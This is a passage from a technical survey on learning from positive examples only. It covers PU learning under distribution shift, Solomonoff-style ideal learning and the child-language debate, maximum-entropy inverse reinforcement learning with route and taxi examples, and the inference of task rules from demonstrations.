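Unlabeled data often come from the wrong population. For example, a hospital might have confirmed cases from its own patients but take its unlabeled records from the whole country. If the unlabeled records came from the right population, Denis's approach would cover every class that is PAC-learnable from labeled examples. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) ask in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* how far the two populations can differ.

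Let D* be the true background, on which the learner's error counts, and D the distribution of the unlabeled sample. They assume that for every set S,

D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q),

for known numbers σ between 0 and 1 and q of at least 1. Anything common in the true background must then be reasonably common in the unlabeled sample. If half of the unlabeled records come from the true background and the rest are irrelevant, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. It fails if the hospital treats children and the unlabeled records contain none.

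Under this assumption, every class with finite VC dimension d is learnable from about d/(εσ)^(2q) examples of each kind, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without any information about the background, even halfspaces in the plane are not learnable from positive examples.

The least-mass rule can fail here. In an example from the same paper, the candidates are half-lines, the positive examples are uniform on [−1, 1] and the unlabeled examples are uniform on [−2, 2]. The target might be all numbers from −1 up, with a true background on [−2, 1], or all numbers up to 1, with a true background on [−1, 2]. The data are identical in both cases, and both half-lines have the same mass in the unlabeled sample. A learner that picks the wrong half-line misclassifies a third of the true background.

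Lee and colleagues solve this by applying the rule repeatedly:

1. Choose a half-line with the least mass, say the numbers from −1 up.
2. Delete the unlabeled examples outside it, which leaves those on [−1, 2].
3. Apply the rule again. The numbers up to 1 now have less mass, so the learner chooses them.
4. Guess the intersection of the two choices, [−1, 1].

This guess has zero error in both cases, because the parts of the two half-lines that it leaves out lie outside the true background. The learner therefore succeeds without finding out which half-line was the target. The guess isn't itself a half-line, and Lee and colleagues use the example to show that a learner restricted to the original candidates can't always succeed.

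## Identifying computable distributions, and the dispute over child language (from 2007)

The successful learners described so far have relied on fairly specific knowledge, such as a list of candidate grammars, a minimum probability for each string or a background distribution. In 2007, the psychologist Nick Chater and the computer scientist Paul Vitányi asked what a learner could do assuming only that some computer could have produced the data. They were responding to a long-standing argument in linguistics that children must be born with knowledge of grammar because positive examples alone could never teach them which sentences are wrong.

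### Predicting with every program at once

Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, treat everything a child hears as one long sequence of binary digits. They assume that a computer program generated this sequence using coin tosses. This assumption is much weaker than i.i.d. sampling, because the sentences don't have to be independent and their probabilities can change during a conversation.

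The learner's method comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proved the main theorem in 1978. Suppose we feed coin tosses to a general-purpose computer and it runs them as a program. A given program of l bits has probability 2⁻ˡ, so a short program is much more likely than a long one. Let λ(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. After seeing x, the learner assigns probability λ(x0)/λ(x) to the next digit being 0. This is a weighted average over all programs that reproduce the data so far, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight.

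Let μ be the true distribution and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that generates data from it. A random program can produce x by starting with those K(μ) bits, which has probability 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵘ⁾ (writing u for μ in the exponent), and then generating x as the source would. Therefore

λ(x) ≥ μ(x) / 2^K(μ).

However long the data, the learner's probability for them is never smaller than the true probability by more than this fixed factor. Solomonoff's theorem turns this into a limit on errors. If sₙ is the expected squared difference between the learner's probability and the true probability that the n-th digit is 0, then

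s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ).

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the expected squared errors in the learner's probabilities add up to at most 347 over an infinite sequence. On average, the learner's probability is therefore off by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 digits.

Chater and Vitányi derive a similar bound for overgeneralization. Suppose the learner gives 10% of its probability to next words that the language doesn't allow. Even if it divides the remaining 90% perfectly among the allowed words, it gives the word that comes next only 0.9 times its true probability, a loss of log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. A learner that kept making this mistake would lose 1,000 bits in about 6,600 words, but the inequality above limits the expected loss over the whole sequence to K(μ) bits.

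The total probability that the learner gives to ungrammatical words over an infinite sequence therefore has a finite expected value. The paper states the bound as K(μ)/ln 2, or about 1.44 · K(μ), but the steps of its proof give a tighter bound of K(μ) · ln 2, or about 0.69 · K(μ). If the learner guessed the next word at every point, it would make at most 693 ungrammatical guesses on average for a 1,000-bit source, however long the sequence.

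The learner never gives a possible word a probability of zero, because every sequence that the source can produce is the output of some program. It may still give the word far too low a probability, but for the same source, the expected number of words whose probability it underestimates by a factor of 100 or more is at most 192.

All these bounds depend on K(μ), which may be enormous for real speech. What people say next depends on their beliefs, the weather and what has just happened, and the program for the source has to account for all of these. The proof also assumes that speakers never make grammatical mistakes.

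The learner learns to predict well, but it doesn't identify a language. It may keep giving tiny probabilities to sentences outside the language, and it may disagree with other speakers about infinitely many sentences that people almost never say. Chater and Vitányi think this is the right standard for children, since two native speakers probably disagree about infinitely many sentences too.

No computer can carry out this method exactly, because calculating λ(x) requires knowing which programs ever output x, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. A computer can raise its estimate toward λ(x) by running more programs for longer, but it can't tell how far off the estimate still is. Chater and Vitányi leave open how well a learner that approximates λ would do.

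### Settling on the exact distribution

*The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* claimed a stronger theorem for a learner that a computer can run. Given i.i.d. sentences from any computable distribution, the learner would almost surely settle on that exact distribution. A distribution is computable if a program can calculate the probability of any string to any desired precision. The theorem is false in this form, and its authors later withdrew it.

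The corrected version, in *Identification of Probabilities*, requires the distribution to belong to a set of computable distributions that a program can list. Angluin had proved nearly the same result in 1988.

1. After n examples, take the first n candidates on the list.
2. Compare each candidate's probabilities with the observed frequencies. Check every string that has appeared, and enough of the candidate's other strings that those left unchecked have a total probability below 1/√n.
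3. Reject the candidate if any probability differs from the observed frequency by √(ln n / n) or more.
4. Guess the first candidate that remains.

This margin is about 0.083 after 1,000 examples, 0.030 after 10,000 and 0.0037 after a million. It shrinks slowly enough for the true distribution to pass. For any one string, the chance that its frequency differs from its true probability by the margin or more is at most 2/n². These chances have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma such a difference almost surely occurs only finitely often, and a stronger theorem covers all strings at once. A wrong candidate differs from the true distribution by some fixed amount on at least one string, so it fails permanently once the margin is small enough. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the true one, so the guess eventually stops changing.

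The learner chooses the earliest candidate on the list that fits the observed frequencies within a set margin. An earlier outline, Vitányi and Chater's *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013), instead chose the candidate that fit best. Suppose the data are tosses of a fair coin, the list contains every fraction as a possible bias, and 520 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads. The fraction 13/25 fits perfectly, while 1/2 is off by 0.02. A learner that always chose the closest fit would keep abandoning 1/2 for more complicated fractions. With a margin of 0.083, both fractions pass, and the learner keeps 1/2 because it comes earlier on the list.

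The theorem covers probabilistic grammars whose rule probabilities are fractions, and any distribution that a program can calculate within a fixed time limit. It also covers sets for which a program can list only the non-members. One example is the set of all programs that print each digit of a coin's bias by a given deadline. A computer can't confirm that a program will meet every deadline, but it will eventually detect any program that misses one. The learner works from the list of programs it hasn't yet ruled out, and the beginning of that list stops changing after a finite time.

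The same approach works for Markov chains, in which the probability of the next item depends only on the current one. The chain must be ergodic, so that its long-run frequencies converge. The learner has to count how often each item follows each possible current item, because overall frequencies aren't enough. For example, a chain that switches between a and b 90% of the time produces equal numbers of each on average, as does a fair coin.

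### When each item can depend on all earlier ones

If the data points can depend on each other in any way, long-run frequencies may not exist. The 2017 paper therefore uses a different test of fit, due to Per Martin-Löf. A sequence is typical for a distribution over sequences if it passes every computable test of randomness for that distribution. Equivalently, a code based on the distribution never uses more than some fixed number of bits beyond the shortest description of the data so far.

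The learner again needs a list of candidates, each repeated infinitely often, and the data must be typical for at least one of them. At each step, the learner estimates how many extra bits each candidate has needed so far, compared with the shortest description of the data, and guesses the first candidate whose estimate is smaller than its position on the list. If a good candidate never needs more than 40 extra bits, its copies from position 41 onward always pass. A bad candidate's extra bits grow without limit, so every copy of it eventually fails. The shortest description is uncomputable, but a computer can find shorter and shorter descriptions. The estimates therefore only increase, and an eliminated copy never returns.

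This learner always settles on a distribution that could have produced the data, but it may not be the one that did. Suppose the sequence is a, a, a, forever. One source produces only a's. Another tosses a coin at the start and then produces either a's forever or exactly 100 a's followed by b's forever. The sequence is typical for both. After 100 a's, the probability that the next symbol is an a is 1 under the first source and 1/2 under the second. Nothing in the data so far shows which prediction is right.

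### Why the claim for all computable distributions failed

The original proof, in a 2012 preprint, was meant to construct a list of all computable distributions by listing all the "semi-distributions", whose probabilities add up to at most 1, and picking out those whose probabilities add up to exactly 1. A program can do the first step but not the second, as the computable version of Angluin's misleading distribution shows.

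Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014) proved in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* that a learner cannot manage without a list, even for coin tosses. No algorithm can identify the bias of every coin whose bias is a computable number. This holds even for a weaker goal, in which the learner may change its guess forever as long as its guesses eventually all fit the data to within some fixed bound.

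For a learner that must settle on the exact bias, the idea behind Angluin's misleading distributions gives a fairly simple proof. We start with a fair coin and simulate the learner until it very probably guesses a program whose output is extremely close to 1/2. We then change the bias by an amount too small to have noticeably affected the tosses so far, but large enough to make that guess wrong. We wait for the learner to catch up with the new bias, then change it again by a much smaller amount, and so on. If the learner ever fails to catch up, it fails on the current bias. Otherwise the biases approach a limit, which a program can compute by simulating the learner. For a coin with that limiting bias, the learner is very probably wrong at infinitely many sample sizes.

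This doesn't contradict the corrected theorem. A learner that lists all fractions will identify any coin whose bias is a fraction, but it will never guess a bias of π/4. Bienvenu and colleagues also show that an even weaker goal is achievable. For data from any computable source, an algorithm can eventually guess only distributions for which the data are typical. The guesses may keep changing, however, and there is no fixed bound on how well they fit.

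Vitányi and Chater had already narrowed their claim in the 2013 preprint, after corresponding with Bienvenu. The 2017 paper describes the error.

### What follows for children

Many linguists took Gold's theorem as evidence for innate grammar. English speakers accept "Who do you think will win?" but reject "Who do you think that will win?" A textbook by Stephen Crain and Diane Lillo-Martin, for example, argued that the constraint behind this must be innate, because constraints rule sentences out and children hear only positive examples. Chater and Vitányi reply that a learner who kept expecting sentences like the second would make prediction errors without end, which their theorem excludes for the ideal learner.

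*Identification of Probabilities* adds an argument that doesn't depend on any theorem. English allows "I like singing", "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing", but not "I enjoy to sing". No innate principle of grammar could plausibly explain this difference between the two verbs, yet children learn it, so they must have some way to learn restrictions without being told about them.

Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, follow Johnson in objecting that Gold's theorem requires success on every text, while a child only has to learn from the kind of speech children hear. But as Johnson also argued, the theorem still applies to statistical learners.

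Heinz (2012), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, develops this second point, arguing that the difference between Gold's negative result and Horning's positive one comes largely from which data the learner has to handle. Many authors instead conclude from the two results that statistical learning is more powerful. The table shows, for several settings, whether one learner can identify all the finite languages and also an infinite one.

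| Positive examples on which the learner must succeed | Possible? |
|---|---|
| Every text | No |
| Every text, but only with probability above 2/3 | No |
| Random draws from any distribution on the target | No |
| Every text that a program can generate | No |
| Every text that a primitive recursive program can generate | Yes |
| Random draws from a distribution on a known list | Yes |

The fifth row is a less famous result from Gold's 1967 paper, and it involves no probability. It requires the text to be generated by a primitive recursive program. Such programs use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, so they always finish. A computer can list these programs, and the learner guesses the first one whose output matches the text so far. With this restriction, the learner can learn every language whose members a program can list.

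Computability alone isn't enough to make learning possible, although Heinz treats the data being computable as the main reason that learning succeeds. The fourth row shows this for texts, and Bienvenu and colleagues showed it for distributions. In both successful cases, the learner has a list of the possible sources. Random sampling helps because the learner can test the distributions on such a list against observed frequencies.

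Heinz also doubts that real speech meets the assumption. A fixed distribution would have to cover every sentence a person ever hears, although what people say depends on many things besides language. He finds "virtually no evidence" that children's input is restricted in the required way, and much more evidence that human languages belong to narrow classes, some of which learners can identify from every text. Clark and Lappin are more optimistic. Researchers can measure sentence lengths and the frequencies of words and constructions in the speech that children hear, and Clark and Lappin see no reason to think that its distribution is pathological.

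Chater and Vitányi's 2007 result avoids the objection about a fixed distribution, which Heinz calls a real advance, but its learner is uncomputable. Heinz points out that if we allow uncomputable learners, the answer in the fourth row of the table also becomes yes, even without any probability. The 2007 result therefore can't show that random sampling makes the difference.

### Computing cost as the obstacle

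Clark and Lappin think that both sides have paid too much attention to whether the data contain enough information. They also deny that Gold's theorem implies innate restrictions on what a child can consider. The theorem limits which languages a learner is guaranteed to learn from every text, but the learner may be able to guess many more.

One of their examples is a learner that expects to hear shorter sentences before longer ones. As long as this holds, it assumes that any sentence shorter than the latest one is ungrammatical if it hasn't heard it, and it chooses the smallest context-sensitive grammar (a very general type) that fits. If a shorter sentence follows a longer one, it switches to memorizing what it hears. Gold's definition requires success on every text, including those that are out of order, so by that definition this learner can learn only finite languages. But it can learn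 any context-sensitive language from a text in the right order. Someone who knew only which languages it could learn from every text would badly underestimate the range of languages it could consider.

Clark and Lappin think the real obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find the right grammar. This is also a problem for the best-known theory of innate grammar, in which a child is born knowing the general plan of all languages and only has to set a small number of yes/no switches. Thirty switches allow about a billion grammars. A finite set like this is learnable by Gold's standard, but finding the right settings may take too long. The hardness proofs based on noisy parity use finite sets of this kind.

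These proofs concern the worst cases, which children evidently don't face. Clark and Lappin therefore look for kinds of grammar that are easy to learn. The efficient methods they review mostly use categories the learner can define by observation, such as groups of phrases that occur in the same contexts. For instance, after hearing "the cat slept", "the dog slept" and "I saw the cat", a learner of this kind infers that "I saw the dog" is also a sentence. For some context-free languages, and a few languages beyond the context-free class, such inferences provably lead to the right language in a reasonable time. But few words in natural languages are interchangeable in every context, so the simplest versions of these methods are too strict. Clark and Lappin describe newer versions in which categories can overlap.

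Most of this work concerns only which sentences belong to the language. A child also has to learn how a sentence's structure relates to its meaning. Clark and Lappin regard the results on that problem as first steps.

### Estimates and experiments

A learner guaranteed to succeed with unlimited data might still need more than a childhood provides. In 2010, Anne Hsu and Chater estimated how much exposure a learner would need to acquire particular restrictions, using a method that *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* summarizes. One restriction is that English speakers can shorten "going to" to "gonna" in "I'm going to leave" but not in "I'm going to the store".

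Like Horning's learner, theirs minimizes the number of bits needed to state the grammar and encode the data. A grammar that allows "gonna" everywhere is shorter, but it needs extra bits for every "going to" before a place, to record that the speaker didn't shorten it. Adding the restriction makes the grammar longer but removes the need for those extra bits. Suppose, for illustration, that the restriction takes 100 bits to state and shortens the encoding of each relevant sentence by half a bit. The learner will adopt it after 200 such sentences, or four years at 50 a year. Until then it overgeneralizes, as children often do before they learn the correct rule.

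Hsu and Chater applied this to 17 constructions:

- five contractions, including "gonna" and "wanna";
- leaving out the word "that";
- six verbs such as "donate" and "whisper", which don't allow sentences like "I donated the library a book";
- five verbs such as "disappear" and "arrive", which don't take an object, as in "The magician disappeared the rabbit".

They took frequencies from a corpus of 385 million words of American English, 90% of it written. Recordings of speech to children would have been more suitable, but they contained enough examples of only four of the constructions. Some restrictions were learnable within a few years, while others would take longer than a human lifetime. These times depend on how many symbols the learner's grammar contains. Assuming 200 symbols instead of 100,000 roughly halves all the times but leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

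For the few constructions with data from children, the estimates matched children's judgments better than simple frequency did. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi then tested all 17 on adults. They reasoned that if a restriction is easy to learn, people should see a larger difference between sentences that obey it and sentences that break it. They compared the adults' ratings with the estimated learning times and with the predictions of a rival theory, that people reject a form because they have heard the verb so often in other forms. They concluded that the results support the possibility that people acquire these restrictions by general-purpose statistical learning.

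This evidence is indirect, because a correlation across constructions doesn't show how anyone learned them. The longest estimates are also a problem for the theory. If adults reliably reject a sentence that the model would need more than a lifetime to rule out, either they learned the restriction some other way or the corpus and the encoding misrepresent what was available to them.

Yang and Piantadosi built a program learner and tested it on strings from 74 artificial languages, including many that psychologists had used in experiments. In the version published in 2022, the learner found the right rule for almost all the languages from fairly small numbers of positive examples, even though its hypotheses could be any program. Its preference for short programs plays the same role as the weights in Solomonoff's method, but it searches for good programs instead of averaging over all of them.

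Such a search is too slow for real English. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, train a neural network on many small artificial languages drawn from a prior that favors simple rules. The network acquires a similar preference and does not have to search through programs for each new language. It can then learn new artificial languages from few examples and aspects of English syntax from naturally occurring sentences.

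## Expert demonstrations treated as samples (2008)

Missing demonstrations can be evidence in the same way as missing sentences, if the learner has a model of how often an expert would choose each possible trajectory. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed such a model in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treating an expert's trajectories as random draws in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. For example, if a route looks attractive but no driver takes it, the learner lowers the value it assigns to the features that made the route look attractive.

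### Recovering a reward from behavior

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function gives a number for each step, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning uses the reward function to try to find an optimal policy, one with the highest expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from an expert's behavior.

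Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that assuming the expert is optimal leaves too many possible reward functions. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behavior optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration. They suggested choosing a reward that makes the expert's policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible.

Imperfect behavior causes another problem. Suppose a driver has three routes to work, of 10, 12 and 14 miles, and takes them 6, 3 and 1 times in ten days. If the reward depends only on distance and every trip is optimal, the three routes must be equally good, so the weight on distance must be zero.

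In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to match the expert's performance without necessarily finding the true reward. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance and number of left turns. Two policies with the same average feature totals then earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are, so a learner can do as well as the expert by matching the expert's averages.

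The number of demonstrations this requires depends on the number of features but not the number of states. Suppose there are ten features and each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, so the total reward is at most 10. About 48,000 demonstrations are then enough to come within 0.5 of the expert's total with 95% confidence, according to Abbeel and Ng's worst-case bound.

But many policies have the same averages. The driver in the example averages 11 miles, as does someone who alternates between the 10-mile and 12-mile routes, or who takes the 10-mile route three times out of four and the 14-mile route otherwise. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm mixes policies that are each optimal for some set of weights. With distance as the only feature, any nonzero weight makes either the shortest or the longest route optimal. The algorithm would therefore mix the 10-mile and 14-mile routes and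 never use the 12-mile route, which the driver took three times.

### The distribution with the most entropy

Ziebart and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by choosing the distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those that match the observed averages. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference among trajectories beyond what the averages require.

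Let f(τ) be the feature totals of a trajectory τ, and let f̃ be their average over the demonstrations. When actions have certain outcomes, the problem is to maximize

−Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1.

Attaching a multiplier θ to the first condition and c to the second, and setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero, gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + c = 0.

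Solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ′)).

The partition function Z(θ) sums over all possible trajectories τ′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we interpret the multipliers θ as reward weights, θ·f(τ) is the trajectory's total reward.

The same weights also maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood per demonstration is

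L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ),

and its gradient is the observed feature average minus the average the model expects:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ).

With a weight of zero on distance, the model gives the three routes equal probability, for an average of 12 miles. The driver averaged 11, so the gradient is −1 and the learner lowers the weight. The model's average matches the driver's at a weight of about −0.42 per mile, where the routes have probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. The driver took them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. L(θ) has no local maxima other than the global one, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

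A real road network has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the partition function backward from the destination. For each road leaving a junction, they multiply the exponential of the road's reward by the partition function at its far end. The sum of these products is the junction's partition function, and each road's share of the sum is the probability of taking it. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each road, and from those the expected features.

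### Routes that nobody takes

If the learner gives each route its own reward instead of deriving rewards from distance, the best fit reproduces the driver's frequencies exactly. The 10-mile route's reward is then higher than the 12-mile route's by ln(6/3) ≈ 0.69 and higher than the 14-mile route's by ln(6/1) ≈ 1.79. Only these differences matter, because adding the same amount to all three rewards doesn't change the probabilities.

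A reward of zero for every route no longer fits the driver's trips, because it predicts that the driver will use all three routes equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that, in the maximum-entropy model, a constant reward does not account for all behavior. The fitted rewards make the ten trips about 7 times more probable than equal rewards do, and 100 trips in the same proportions about 500 million times more probable.

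Suppose there is also a fourth route, which the driver never takes. When each route has its own reward, the gradient for that reward is the route's share of the demonstrations minus its probability under the model. The fourth route's share is zero, so the gradient is negative and the learner keeps lowering the reward. The more probable an unused route is under the model, the faster its reward falls. If the fourth route has probability q, the chance that ten trips all avoid it is (1 − q)¹⁰. That is 35% for q = 0.1 and 90% for q = 0.01, and it reaches 100% only at q = 0. The best-fitting reward is therefore minus infinity, although ten trips are weak evidence that the driver would never take the route.

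Shared features prevent this. Suppose distance is again the only feature and the unused fourth route is 12 miles long. It must have the same reward as the other 12-mile route, and the model gives each of them a probability of 3/16. The weight on distance changes from −0.42 to −0.55 per mile, because the driver now seems to pass up more chances to drive 12 miles. If the fourth route is 10 miles long instead, the weight rises to −0.20, because ignoring a short route suggests that distance matters less.

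The problem returns if some feature, such as crossing a particular bridge, occurs only in trajectories that nobody demonstrated. One solution is to require the averages to match only approximately. If the four routes have separate rewards and each probability may differ from its observed share by up to five percentage points, the maximum-entropy probabilities are 55%, 25%, 15% and 5%. The unused route's reward is then ln 11 below that of the most common route. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing such margins is equivalent to penalizing large weights.

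Another solution is to use a prior. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine a prior over rewards with the likelihood of the expert's actions, which gives a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. For the four routes, a simple Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior on their probabilities gives the unused route an estimated probability of (0 + 1)/(10 + 4), or about 7%, after ten trips. Horning used the same rule for the probabilities in a grammar. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer Bayesian methods in one respect, because they retain every compatible reward, but report that these methods had worked only in fairly simple environments.

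### Random outcomes and hidden reasons

The formula for P(τ) assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its outcomes, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behavior. In a counterexample from Gleave and Toyer, an agent can take a safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads somewhere worth −100. If later rewards count in full, the weights are e for the safe path, e/2 for a successful shortcut and almost zero for a failed one. The formula therefore predicts that a third of all trips will be successful shortcuts and almost none will be failed ones, which is impossible because half of all shortcuts fail.

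In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues solved this by maximizing causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices and not the randomness in their outcomes. The solution works backward from the end of the task:

- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the expected value of V at the next state
- V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)
- π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, Q is the value of that action, V is the value of the state, and π is the policy. In the example, the value of the shortcut is −49.5, the average of 1 and −100, and the model takes it about once in 10²² trips. When outcomes are certain, these equations reduce to the 2008 formula.

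Economists had been using an equivalent model, dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. In this model, people always choose the best action, but each action's value includes a random shock that they can see and the economist can't. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that if the shocks are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the two models predict exactly the same behavior. For instance, if three routes have rewards of 0, −ln 2 and −ln 6, their chances of having the highest total after the shocks are added are 60%, 30% and 10%. So we can't tell from the data whether the driver took the 14-mile route by mistake or had an errand along the way.

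### Reasons for the exponential form

The exponential form is a modeling choice, which Ziebart and colleagues defend partly by comparing it with earlier models, including the one behind Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In those models, the probability of taking an action at a junction grows exponentially with the value of the best route that begins with that action. Suppose three routes from A to B have equal rewards, and two of them share their first road. The earlier models give the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and these probabilities can change for the return trip. The maximum-entropy model gives each route 1/3 in both directions. More generally, it gives equal probabilities to routes with equal rewards, and the route with the highest reward is always the most probable.

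*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, adds that the model never gives a demonstration zero probability, so it can handle imperfect experts. Unlike the earlier models, its likelihood also has no local maxima below the global one.

Treating every route as a separate option can also give odd results. If two of the three routes differ by only one block, the model still gives them a combined 2/3 of the trips, although most drivers would regard them as one route. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, because such a model predicts that painting half of a city's red buses blue will persuade some drivers to take the bus.

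None of these arguments shows that experts behave this way. The entropy principle is a rule for what a learner should assume when it has only the feature averages. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the standard models of experts, including this one, as wrong in most real situations.

### Comparison with probabilistic grammars

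Horning's learner and the maximum-entropy learner both treat positive examples as random draws and compare hypotheses by likelihood.

| | Probabilistic grammar | Maximum-entropy model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive example | Sentence | Trajectory |
| Assumed source | Independent draws from a grammar on a known list | Independent draws from an expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features |
| Hypothesis | Rules and their probabilities | Reward weights |
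| Likelihood of one example | Product of the probabilities of the rules used, summed over derivations | Exponential of total reward, divided by the partition function |
| What absence shows | The grammar probably gives the sentence little or no probability | The trajectory probably has a low reward |
| What gets zero probability | Sentences the rules can't produce | Only trajectories that are physically impossible |

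The last row shows the most important difference. Two grammars can have different supports, so choosing between them can settle which sentences belong to the language. With finite weights, every maximum-entropy model gives a positive probability to every possible trajectory, so all the hypotheses have the same support. The learner can find out how strongly an expert prefers some trajectories to others, but not which ones are unacceptable. If a driver never runs a red light, the model learned from that driver makes running one very unlikely but not impossible. The next section covers methods for inferring constraints, which can rule trajectories out.

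The maximum-entropy learner's search is much easier because it can follow a gradient, whereas Horning's learner had to enumerate grammars. But someone has to choose the features in advance, so its task is closer to estimating the probabilities in a grammar whose rules are already known.

### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The states were the road network's segments, which numbered over 300,000, with 900,000 possible transitions between them. The researchers discarded trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, then used about 1,850 trips for training and 7,403 for testing. The 22 features described the types of road, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns on each route.

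Given the start and end of each test trip, they compared the route each model predicted with the one the driver took.

| Model | Average distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log probability of real routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Junction-by-junction choice | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
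| Junction-by-junction choice, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin method searches for weights that make the demonstrated route better than the alternatives by a clear margin. The maximum-entropy model predicted only slightly more of each route than the junction-by-junction model, but it assigned the real routes about 2.9 times as much probability on average (geometric mean). A later version that included time of day, accidents, construction and congestion reached 82.6% and 61.0% on the first two measures.

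To save time, the partition function covered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes, so the absence of any other route from the demonstrations had no effect on the learned weights. The scores measure how well the model predicts routes, but they don't establish that the learned costs are the ones the drivers cared about.

### Later methods

The 2008 algorithm needs a complete model of the environment and must solve a planning problem each time it updates the weights. Most of its successors use approximations to avoid this. Guided cost learning (2016) estimates the partition function from sampled trajectories and keeps adjusting how it samples them. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the learner's and obtains a reward from the classifier. Gleave and Toyer report that both methods worked on simulated robots with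 continuous movements, although most of the theory behind them assumes that each action in a given state has only one possible outcome.

Kang also describes methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded behavior, including IQ-Learn (2021), a maximum-likelihood method from 2023, and a gradient-based method from 2025. The 2025 method applies to both the economists' model and inverse reinforcement learning.

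The original likelihood is still used for small problems. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) used it to infer forbidden squares on a six-by-six grid from 20 trajectories by two kinds of expert. Their method found the forbidden squares but also marked several permitted squares as forbidden because neither kind of expert had visited them.

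## Inferring forbidden actions and task rules (from 2018)

A task rule is a yes-or-no condition on trajectories, such as "reach a charger without touching lava". A constraint is a simple task rule that forbids certain states or actions. Inferring task rules from demonstrations is the closest counterpart to learning a language from sentences, because a rule divides trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones just as a language divides strings into members and non-members. To avoid overgeneralizing, most methods in this section estimate how often someone who ignored a rule would break it.

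### Comparing the demonstrator with random behavior

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy principle to task rules. In their example, a robot moving around a grid of colored tiles has to reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it steps in blue water, it has to visit a brown drying tile before it recharges. This last requirement depends on the robot's history, so a reward attached to individual tiles can't express it.

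Let r be the probability that a robot choosing its actions at random would satisfy a rule, and p the probability that the demonstrator does. Let P₀(τ) be the probability that random actions produce the trajectory τ. If "satisfies the rule" is the only feature the learner has to match, the maximum-entropy distribution is

P(τ) = P₀(τ) · p/r if τ satisfies the rule, and P(τ) = P₀(τ) · (1 − p)/(1 − r) if it doesn't.

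Suppose random behavior satisfies a rule 10% of the time and the demonstrator satisfies it 90% of the time. Each success is then 9 times more probable from the demonstrator than from random behavior, and each failure is 9 times less probable. Four successes and one failure still favor the rule by 9³, or 729 to 1. The demonstrations don't need labels, and some can be failures.

If every demonstration satisfies the rule and p is 1, each one contributes a factor of 1/r. If random behavior satisfies one rule 10% of the time and another 50% of the time, five demonstrations that satisfy both favor the first by 5⁵, or 3,125 to 1. This is the least-mass rule for a known background distribution, with random behavior as the background.

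In practice the learner doesn't know p, so it uses the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule. "Avoid lava" and "touch lava" would then get the same score, because a demonstrator who always avoids lava also always fails to touch it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as random behavior.

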